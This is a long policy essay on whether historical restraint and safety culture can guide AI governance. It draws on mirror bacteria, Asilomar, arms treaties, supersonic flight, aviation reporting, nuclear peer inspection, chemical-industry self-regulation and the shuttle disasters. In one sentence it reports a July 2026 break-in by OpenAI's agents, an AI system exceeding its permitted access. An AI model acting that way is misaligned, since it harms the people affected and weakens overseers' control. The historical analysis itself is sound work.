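In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium unless compelling evidence showed it to be safe. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and living things normally use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants while evading most of their defences. Some of the scientists who signed the warning had been working towards mirror life.

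The signatories thought a mirror cell was at least a decade away and would need substantial investment and several technical advances. Funders and a small number of laboratories could therefore prevent it now by declining to start the work, and nobody has a finished product to protect. The signatories didn't object to making mirror versions of individual molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. But the same advances could bring a whole mirror cell closer, which makes it harder in the long run to allow one and prevent the other.

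The halt has no end date, and so far there has been nothing for anyone to evade. Scientists can study the danger without creating the organism, for instance by testing how immune cells respond to mirror molecules. In response to doubts that a mirror bacterium could find enough food of the right handedness, the signatories said it could probably live on nutrients that have no handedness.

Mirror life was also a subject at the February 2025 meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, where about 300 people discussed the future of biotechnology, including the use of AI in biology. Scientists, funders and policymakers discussed mirror life again in Paris that June and in Manchester in September. This discussion began at a much earlier stage of the research than the one in 1974, when laboratories were already planning the experiments. Grace found little evidence that the participants at Asilomar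 had prepared for dangers fifteen or more years away.

### How closely AI resembles these cases

Grace wrote in her 2015 comparison that AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce the risks of AI. That difference has largely disappeared, since leading AI scientists and chief executives have signed the statements of the past three years. The number of organisations also looks favourable, because a meeting of the handful of frontier companies could be much smaller than the one at Asilomar.

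However, those companies have no equivalent of NIH. A biologist who ignored the guidelines in 1977 risked losing most of the funding for the work, whereas AI companies get their money from investors and customers who may want them to go faster. More developers are also likely to reach today's level of capability as methods and open-weight models spread, just as Boyer and Cohen's method spread beyond the laboratories where scientists first worried about it.

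The comparison with AI is weakest on commercial stakes. The participants at Asilomar noted that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet. Within three years laboratories were racing to copy the insulin gene, and the first known breach happened during that race. The patent on Boyer and Cohen's method later earned $250 million. Cook-Deegan compares the scientists to racing drivers who would hold their positions for a few laps but wouldn't accept "a permanent governor on the engine". Berg came to doubt that an Asilomar-style meeting would work for newer technologies, because they are "often entwined with economic self-interest". Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* draws the same contrast between the university scientists of the 1970s and today's AI companies.

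Companies can accept restraint even when they have a commercial interest in a technology. Most companies working with recombinant DNA followed the NIH guidelines, although they weren't required to. But the guidelines let them continue their work, and NIH repeatedly relaxed the precautions from 1979 onward. Their compliance is better evidence that AI companies would accept shared safeguards than that they would accept a long halt.

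Outsiders could also see more of what biologists were doing than they can see of work inside AI companies. Scientists wanted to publish, local committees reviewed their experiments, and a public-records request exposed Thomas's missing paperwork. But Cline and He kept their most important decisions secret until it was too late to stop them. An AI company can train a model in its own data centre without publishing anything, and outsiders may learn of it only when the company releases the model or something goes wrong. Embedded evaluators would bring oversight of AI closer to what the local committees gave biology, as long as the evaluators could report what they found.

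Biologists could also relax their rules more easily because they kept using *E. coli* K-12, so evidence from 1977 that it was safe still applied in 1981. AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so a good safety record for one model is much weaker evidence about the next. NIH could exempt most of the field after a few years of reassuring results, but an AI regulator would have to repeat much of the testing for each new generation of models.

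## How have states held back powerful technologies?

Biologists could restrain only the work that they and their funders controlled. Governments can forbid a technology, refuse to fund it or sign a treaty against it, but they compete with other governments that may do none of these things. *Paths Untaken* (2022), published in Verfassungsblog by Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, challenges the common assumption that this competition prevents states from ever giving up a technology that would make them stronger. Maas defines restraint as deciding to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. A six-month pause wouldn't meet that definition, though his survey also covers long delays.

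### Technologies that nobody built

Maas gives examples of powerful technologies that states abandoned or never built. The American physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a weapon for spreading radioactive material. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early project to build something like the internet. States also abandoned most of the 31–38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. In AI, DARPA, the US military's research agency, dropped a ten-year effort to develop "machines that think" in the early 1990s and moved the money to more applied computing.

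Cases like these are easy to miss. People remember the weapons that armies used and the treaties that failed, but a weapon that a committee rejected may appear only in a footnote, if anyone recorded it at all. Hindsight also misleads people about the known cases. Maas warns that when a state drops a technology because of its dangers, later observers tend to assume that the technology could never have worked, and that the state would have raced to develop it if it had been viable.

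Not every abandoned project is a case of restraint. Grace lists nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons among the technologies the world has held back, but she adds that "maybe these just aren't useful". Some of the delays Maas describes are also poor examples of restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it. He attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to drivers who found petrol engines more masculine and better suited to touring, but the short range of early batteries explains much of it.

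Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate. In some cases officials thought the technology was unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and in others they were competing with each other for influence. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". His long list therefore shows that technologies often fail to materialize, but few of the cases involve states turning down something they wanted.

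### A test for a real case

AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, collects a narrower set of cases. In AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, it looks for decisions in which worry about harm to other people, or about ethics, outweighed a strong incentive to go ahead. A test along these lines has four conditions:

1. The technology was feasible with the knowledge and money available.
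2. It was attractive to whoever made the decision.
3. Those people understood what they were giving up and what harm they might prevent.
4. They still declined it, largely because of that harm.

The second condition, that the developer stood to gain from the technology, is the hardest to check. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives the example of human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more, so they may have had little incentive to run the trials. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about incentives the biggest reason to doubt its own cases.

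Grace thinks technologies that failed the second condition are still informative. She argues that if an AI system would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, it is as useless to them as any other bad invention, and they have no underlying economic incentive to build it. This holds for a developer who knows the danger, but not for one who believes that the system will be safe or that the profits will come before the catastrophe.

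### Nuclear weapons

Physicists tried to hold back nuclear knowledge before governments did. Early in 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium atoms can split, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and the effort failed. Secrecy worked better from 1940, when American journals began withholding sensitive papers. Under the arrangement Grace describes, a journal recorded who had made a discovery and released the details later, so scientists could delay publication without losing credit.

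Szilard's effort doesn't pass the test, because he wanted to keep the bomb from Germany and was soon urging the United States to investigate it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a Soviet one.

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and its most dangerous nuclear plants. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations, presented a tougher version that included punishments no country could veto. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were working, whereas the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in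 1949.

Researchers have drawn two lessons for AI from the Baruch Plan, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals will never think it fair to lock in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe are more hopeful because influential people seriously considered giving up the US nuclear monopoly, which suggests that a technological shock can briefly make radical agreements possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mostly supports the more pessimistic view, finding that an international AI agency or monopoly would face some of the obstacles that defeated international control of atomic energy. But it also identifies a shared interest, since no state gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence.

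Later agreements were less ambitious. The 1963 test-ban treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout had alarmed the public, especially after an American test in 1954 sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Other countries could also detect such explosions from far away. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, and Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on how to inspect them. The treaty allowed these tests, which gave the nuclear powers a good substitute for the ones they gave up. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force.

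Under the 1968 non-proliferation treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they received access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, counts only ten that ever acquired it, although dozens could have. One reason is that a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can monitor the plants that make them.

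Sweden comes close to being a case of a state giving up a weapon it wanted, but its leaders gave up the nuclear bomb partly because they had come to want it less. *Efficacy of AI activism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts that Sweden could have built a bomb by the late 1950s and formally ended the programme in 1968. Its leaders had come to think that a small arsenal would deter little and might draw the country into a war. They also wanted the money for the welfare state, and the public had turned against the bomb. The essay estimates, from a few hours of research, that protests made the decision 1–15 percentage points more likely.

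South Africa is a clearer case of a state giving up nuclear weapons than Kazakhstan. It built its own bombs and then dismantled them, though by then the threats that had motivated the programme were receding. Kazakhstan gave up a larger arsenal, inherited from the Soviet Union, but Moscow still controlled the launch codes, so it's doubtful that Kazakhstan had a usable weapon to surrender.

### Biological weapons

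President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. They were also cheap enough for much weaker countries to copy, so the United States had good reason to want nobody to have them. Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention promised never to develop, produce or stockpile them, but the treaty had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

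The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after scientists began defecting in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. AI Impacts calls the programme the best example of a government secretly doing something that most people consider unethical.

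The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that treaties that depend on trust can fail, particularly when the work is easy to hide. A factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons. Negotiators later spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. The convention still has some value, since no government now openly claims a right to these weapons, but the norm against them didn't stop the Soviet Union, which thought it could avoid being caught.

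### Chemical weapons

In 1925, governments banned the use of poison gas in war, after it had killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War. Governments could still make and keep gas, and many did. The European armies of the Second World War held large stocks but hardly used them in battle, partly because the enemy had masks and could retaliate.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further by banning possession and creating an inspectorate. Members declare their stocks and destroy them under supervision, and inspectors visit chemical factories. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares several international security agreements, concludes that powers like these are essential, especially challenge inspections, which a member can request at sites it suspects in another member state. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, so the right to do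 so may work mainly as a deterrent.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds only one other major arms-control agreement outside the nuclear field that has required verification since the Second World War. That treaty covered conventional forces in Europe, and its members have since abandoned it.

In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, the final stockpile declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Disarmament was easier because inspectors could count shells and track the unusual ingredients of nerve gas, and because modern armies had more useful weapons. But Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, later used chemical weapons again. These included chlorine, which countries can't ban outright because it is also used to purify drinking water.

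Such violations are a poor reason to dismiss the treaty. A few governments cheated, but others destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, treats the violations as evidence that containment fails. In his book *The Coming Wave*, which *Efficacy of AI activism* disputes, he argues that for general-purpose technologies "proliferation is the default".

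### The supersonic airliner

The Boeing 2707 would have carried passengers at more than twice the speed of sound. *Efficacy of AI activism* reports that the US government spent over $1 billion on it before the Senate cut the funding in 1971. More than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups had lobbied against it. People particularly disliked the sonic boom. When the government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months in 1964, about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the noise.

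Boeing's supersonic airliner is only a partial example of a state holding back a technology. Airlines wanted it, and Congress understood the objections, but Boeing was struggling with the design and costs were rising fast. *Efficacy of AI activism* suggests that these problems probably mattered more than the protests.

The case is still useful because the United States stopped developing its supersonic airliner while its rivals continued. Supporters of the airliner warned that Europe would take the market. Britain and France finished Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service, so the United States lost much less than the supporters had feared. In 1973 the United States also banned civilian supersonic flight over its land, which made Concorde less attractive to airlines. A country with a large market could therefore restrain a foreign technology without an international agreement.

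### What the successful cases had in common

The table compares the conditions that helped or hindered restraint.

| Technology | Could others detect it? | Value to those who gave it up | Substitute | Public opposition | Earlier disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests above ground | Yes | High | Underground tests | Strong | Fallout in 1954 |
| New nuclear arsenals | Often, through materials and plants | High for some countries | Protection by allies | Strong in some countries | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
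| Biological weapons | Rarely | Doubtful | Nuclear weapons | Moderate | None in modern war on the scale people feared |
| Chemical weapons | Stocks yes, chlorine no | Limited against protected troops | Conventional and nuclear weapons | Strong | First World War |
| Supersonic airliner | Yes | Uncertain profits | Ordinary jets | Strong | None |

Detection strongly affected whether states kept their promises, but substitutes mattered more to whether they made promises at all, because in every row governments could keep most of what they wanted by other means. Substitutes also mattered for CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support a treaty against them once it expected to profit from replacements. According to *Efficacy of AI activism*, frontier models have no obvious substitute, which makes AI companies less likely to accept phasing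 them out.

Disasters have helped states restrict technologies, but they weren't always necessary. European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, despite heavy lobbying and without any accident involving the crops. An unrelated outbreak of "mad cow disease" had already made people anxious about food.

### Which features does AI share?

Vermeer compares AI with four technologies and rates each on the features that affect how well governments can control it.

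| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer is describing biotechnology policy at the time of the Asilomar conference and treats biological weapons separately, which explains the "no" for dual use under genetic engineering, even though it looks wrong today.

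Like nuclear technology, frontier AI has civilian and military uses and takes great expertise and resources to develop, and some people think it could cause a global catastrophe. But commercial uses have driven AI, whereas military uses dominated the early debate about nuclear technology. A nuclear bomb also needs material that inspectors can track, while the finished product of AI development is a digital file. Officials could describe a nuclear war in detail, and the public had seen pictures of Hiroshima. In 2024, Vermeer found the scenarios for an AI catastrophe much vaguer. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 has since given officials a concrete incident, though it killed nobody.

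For about two decades the US government tried to hold back strong encryption, a technology that people can copy, by classing it as a munition and restricting its export. Determined users abroad got it anyway, and American software companies lost business to foreign ones. Some manufacturers built deliberately weakened "export-grade" encryption into their standards, and engineers were still finding security holes from it in 2023. Congress and the courts undermined the controls, and the government largely dismantled them within a few years of a critical report in 1996.

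The better precedent for AI depends on how much equipment a dangerous model needs. If it takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, governments have something physical to control, as they did with uranium. If people can build or run it on ordinary computers, Vermeer expects aggressive controls to fail and possibly do harm. The same model may move from the first case to the second, because training it takes a data centre but copying it doesn't. A government would then have to act before the developer released the weights. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that governments can't take back knowledge that has already spread and should concentrate on AI's most dangerous uses.

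Even a data centre is a less obvious target than a nuclear plant. AI Impacts points out that anyone building a reactor soon reveals what they are doing, while a data centre training an AI may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine.

### Two readings of the record

Maas concludes that states have shown more restraint than their apparent interests would predict, and often more than people at the time expected. Nuclear weapons, for example, have spread less than Kennedy feared. But Maas doesn't claim that AI will be easy to hold back. Some of the abandoned technologies needed many years of work before they could make money, or belonged to a single institution that could cancel them. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each new model while they work on the next, and several are competing.

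Vermeer concludes that AI is "like all these examples, and none of them". A reader made a sharper version of this objection when Grace restated her case in *We can prevent progress*. The reader argued that stopping superintelligence faces three obstacles, which no technology on Grace's list had combined: the danger has little political weight and no scientific consensus behind it, stopping would cost a great deal, and many countries would have to act together quickly. Another reader replied that states have often overcome the second and third obstacles, and that the first only means campaigners haven't won the argument yet.

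The reply is right that the first obstacle can change, and political attention to AI has grown quickly. But examples of states overcoming the obstacles separately are weaker evidence than an example of states overcoming them together would be. The nuclear case had high stakes and needed many countries to cooperate, but everyone had already seen what the weapon could do.

AI may also leave less room for partial success. AI Impacts notes that two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so preventing half of them removes about half the risk. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, controls as good as those on nuclear power would still be inadequate. Having ten nuclear-armed states rather than the 25 Kennedy warned of is a success, but limiting the number of developers of uncontrollable superintelligence in the same way would not make anyone safer if one were enough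 to cause the catastrophe.

Japan's shoguns shut out the outside world for almost 300 years, but Suleyman counts this as a failure because Japan eventually adopted the technologies it had kept out. Eventual adoption is a serious problem for a permanent ban, but less so for a delay. Researchers who want a few more years to make AI safe are asking for a much shorter delay than Japan's.

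## How did other high-risk industries change their safety culture?

When governments allow a dangerous technology, they depend on the people who run it to notice hazards and act on them. Airlines, nuclear power companies and NASA have all had accidents that somebody could have prevented by passing on a warning or listening to one. Airlines and nuclear companies became much better at this. NASA lost a second space shuttle 17 years after the first, in much the same way. The chemical industry responded to its worst disaster with an elaborate code of conduct, which seems to have done little to reduce pollution.

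### Reporting mistakes to someone who can't punish them

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board (Hooey 2021, *Aviation Safety Reporting System*). The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and misread a chart. According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly survived. The United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots but had no way to warn other airlines.

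The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted a national system for sharing such warnings. But the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, so pilots who reported their own mistakes to it would risk punishment. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the pilots' union said the FAA couldn't be the one to receive the reports. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which researched aviation safety but had no power to punish anyone, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It opened in April 1976.

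Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send NASA a report when something goes wrong. Analysts remove the names, look for the cause, and alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards. NASA also publishes lessons in a monthly bulletin, partly to show people that their reports are used. The FAA waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents, crimes or deliberately unsafe acts.

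NASA received 1,464 reports in the system's first three months and sent out 130 alerts. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) counted 108 replies to those alerts, 70 of which said that action was under way. The total has since passed two million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. These figures show that aviation workers trust the system, but not how many accidents it has prevented. NASA warns that voluntary reports aren't a representative sample, so a rise in reports about one hazard may only mean that more people are worried about it.

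Many airlines now run their own reporting programmes, in which the FAA offers similar protection. NASA warns that when reports stay inside a company, managers may be tempted to suppress information that would embarrass the company or help a competitor. A warning may also never reach other companies, as happened with United's in 1974. An AI company's internal hotline for worried staff would have both problems.

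### Teaching juniors to challenge the captain

A reporting system works after the flight has landed, but in two accidents of the late 1970s, crew members needed the captain to listen within minutes or seconds. In March 1977 two jumbo jets collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The captain of one had begun his take-off without clearance. Professional Pilot, a trade magazine, reports that his flight engineer warned him twice that the other plane was still on the runway, and that he dismissed the warnings. In December 1978 a United airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, killing ten people. The captain had been concentrating on a problem with the landing gear, and his crew knew the fuel was low but never made him understand how urgent it was.

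American accident investigators responded by recommending a new kind of training, now called crew resource management. Captains learn to ask for their crew's opinions. Junior officers learn to say exactly what is wrong and what they want the captain to do about it, and to insist if the captain ignores them. United started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981, according to *The evolution of Crew Resource Management training in commercial aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999).

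Many pilots disliked the early courses in crew resource management. United had hired consultants who normally trained corporate managers, and the courses relied heavily on psychological tests and on games that had nothing to do with flying. Psych Safety's *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* reports that pilots dismissed the courses as "charm school". Trainers had more success once they used problems from real cockpits and explained why the training mattered.

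It is hard to measure how many accidents the training has prevented, because airline accidents are rare and aircraft improved at the same time. Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold, but that period began more than twenty years before the first course. Individual flights offer more direct evidence. In 1989 an engine failure left a United DC-10 without working flight controls. Its captain, Alfred Haynes, used ideas from everyone in the cockpit, including an off-duty instructor, and they steered the plane to Sioux City, Iowa, by varying the thrust of the other two engines. The plane broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived, and Haynes gave much of the credit to the training.

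### Nuclear companies that inspect each other

The nuclear industry also failed to pass on a warning. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut off its emergency cooling. The reactor was not damaged, because it was running at low power. An engineer at the company that had designed it urged the company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached the operators of Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 they made the same mistake at nearly full power, and part of the core melted.

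A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to obeying stricter government rules. That December its companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By 2010 it was inspecting 66 sites, run by 26 companies, every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at a plant watching how staff worked, including how they handled simulated emergencies. About a third were permanent inspectors. The rest were on loan from other nuclear companies, so they knew the work well and could take good ideas home.

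INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5, which meant that the plant should shut down. Once a year its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot, in front of people who ran similar plants and could judge the explanation. The industry's mutual insurer also charged lower premiums to plants with better grades, and a company that left INPO risked losing its insurance.

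INPO took years to acquire this authority. According to slides published by CSIS, an American policy institute, some members challenged it during its first five years. The turning point came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO's inspectors reported serious problems from December 1984, including operators asleep at work. Letters and extra inspections failed to fix the problems, and in 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down. INPO assembled a panel that condemned the owner's restart plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

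Nobody can say exactly how much of the industry's later safety record is due to INPO. The United States hasn't had another accident like Three Mile Island, and plants now have far fewer emergency shutdowns. But the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives much of the credit to protesters who learned enough engineering to find faults in particular plants. Safety was also profitable, since even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive's estimate quoted in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

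INPO has also missed at least one serious hazard. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back high-pressure water. INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the plant for years, and the NRC had let the owner postpone a shutdown that was meant for checking that area for cracks. Because INPO keeps its grades secret, outsiders can't easily check how often its inspectors make such mistakes.

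The American nuclear industry's system for policing its own safety may now be weakening. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs belongs to the supplier scheme run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Another, Oklo, which has the support of OpenAI's Sam Altman, hopes to join. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission plans fewer inspections, partly because its chairman considers the industry's safety culture extremely robust. That reasoning won't apply to new companies that stay outside INPO.

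### A chemical industry code without penalties

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Canadian manufacturers launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association adopted it in 1989 and required every member to take part.

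Members had to follow more than 100 management practices, such as having a programme to reduce waste. The association didn't specify how much waste to cut, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year. The association could expel a member that persistently fell short, but had expelled nobody by the late 1990s. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

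King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used US government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more poisonous substances. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that second method relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the study. They therefore hesitated to claim that membership made companies worse, though they were more confident that it hadn't made them better.

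The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so Responsible Care may have helped indirectly. King and Lenox suggest that the programme drew attention to companies outside it, which improved faster after 1990 while members kept improving at their old pace. They also note that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully.

Companies choose whether to join, which could bias the earlier comparison. A company that finds it hard to reduce pollution may join to get help, which would make membership look harmful when it wasn't. To try to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, pressure on Dow Chemical over a plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, but it wouldn't directly change how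 much a Dow plant in Louisiana polluted.

In the 2013 published version, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution from all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of the normal decline. This estimate depends on the assumption that cleaner methods at one plant don't spread to the company's other plants. In an earlier draft, some analyses showed a smaller effect and others showed none. None of these average results suggests that the code reduced pollution. A likely reason is that membership made companies look responsible and reduced the pressure on them.

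The industry changed the programme in 2002. A spokesman quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said that it had modernised the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. The association also began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems. This makes it harder for a company to join and do nothing, but an auditor can confirm that a company has a system for reducing pollution without confirming that pollution has fallen. Neither study shows whether certification worked, because their data end before it began.

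### Challenger and the burden of proof

NASA had been collecting reports of airline pilots' mistakes for almost ten years when it ignored a warning about its own space shuttle. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. They wanted the rings to be at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature at the coldest launch so far, but the forecast was below freezing.

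NASA's managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers asked for time to discuss it privately. One of them told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". The managers then approved the launch over their engineers' objections. A joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven astronauts. The senior officials who gave the final approval did not know about the dispute.

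Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but one of the contractor's engineers later testified that on the night before the Challenger launch, NASA wanted them to prove that it was unsafe. They couldn't, partly because they had analysed their data badly. They concentrated on the flights with damaged seals, one of which had taken place in warm weather, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. If they had included the flights without seal damage, they would have seen that all four launches below 65°F had damaged seals, compared with three out of twenty in warmer weather.

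In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA came to accept damage to a seal gradually, over several years. She rejects the popular explanation that managers knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. Engineers first found the damage in 1981, although the design didn't allow for any. They studied it, decided that the joint still had a good margin of safety and kept flying. With each safe return, further damage seemed more normal, including to the engineers. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. By 1986 NASA considered damage that would once have been a reason to stop an acceptable risk, and people who followed the rules carefully could still approve a disastrous launch.

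Her account is more worrying than the popular one, because replacing a few reckless managers wouldn't solve the problem. If an AI company released several models despite minor test failures and no harm followed, it could come to accept larger failures in the same way.

### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint that had failed and created a new safety office. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam fell off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Under NASA's rules the tank shouldn't have lost foam, but it had done so on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for military satellites to photograph the wing. Managers refused because the engineers couldn't show that the pictures were necessary, which they needed the pictures to do. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged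 wing as Columbia returned, and all seven astronauts died.

The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that NASA had again expected engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe. It concluded that the habits behind the Challenger accident had returned, including schedule pressure and safety staff who stayed silent. NASA's safety office had little independence because much of its money came from the shuttle programme it was supposed to check.

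The board compared NASA unfavourably with the US Navy's submarine force. The Navy lost the submarine Thresher and 129 people in 1963, and within two months it had set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE. The officers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate group of engineers has approved, and a third group checks the work. A manager who is behind schedule can't simply overrule an engineer the way Thiokol's managers did. The Navy has never lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE.

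### Can an organisation prevent every accident?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that even good organisations would eventually fail with some technologies. He thought two properties made a system dangerous, complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. It is tightly coupled if one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving people little time to step in. The Three Mile Island nuclear plant had both properties. During the accident there, a light in the control room suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and the operators had to work out what was happening while dozens of alarms sounded.

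Perrow argued that a complex, tightly coupled system will sooner or later produce a combination of small failures that its operators don't understand in time. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. He also argued that tight coupling requires staff to follow central orders quickly and exactly, while complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgment. He thought no organisation could do both, and he wanted the United States to abandon nuclear power.

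Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which had few serious accidents despite doing dangerous work all day. They found that officers on carriers give orders in the usual way during routine work, but when something goes wrong, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can stop a landing. In one well-known story, a sailor on the USS Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The crew sent the airborne planes to bases on land until the tool was found, and the next day the sailor's commander praised him at a formal ceremony.

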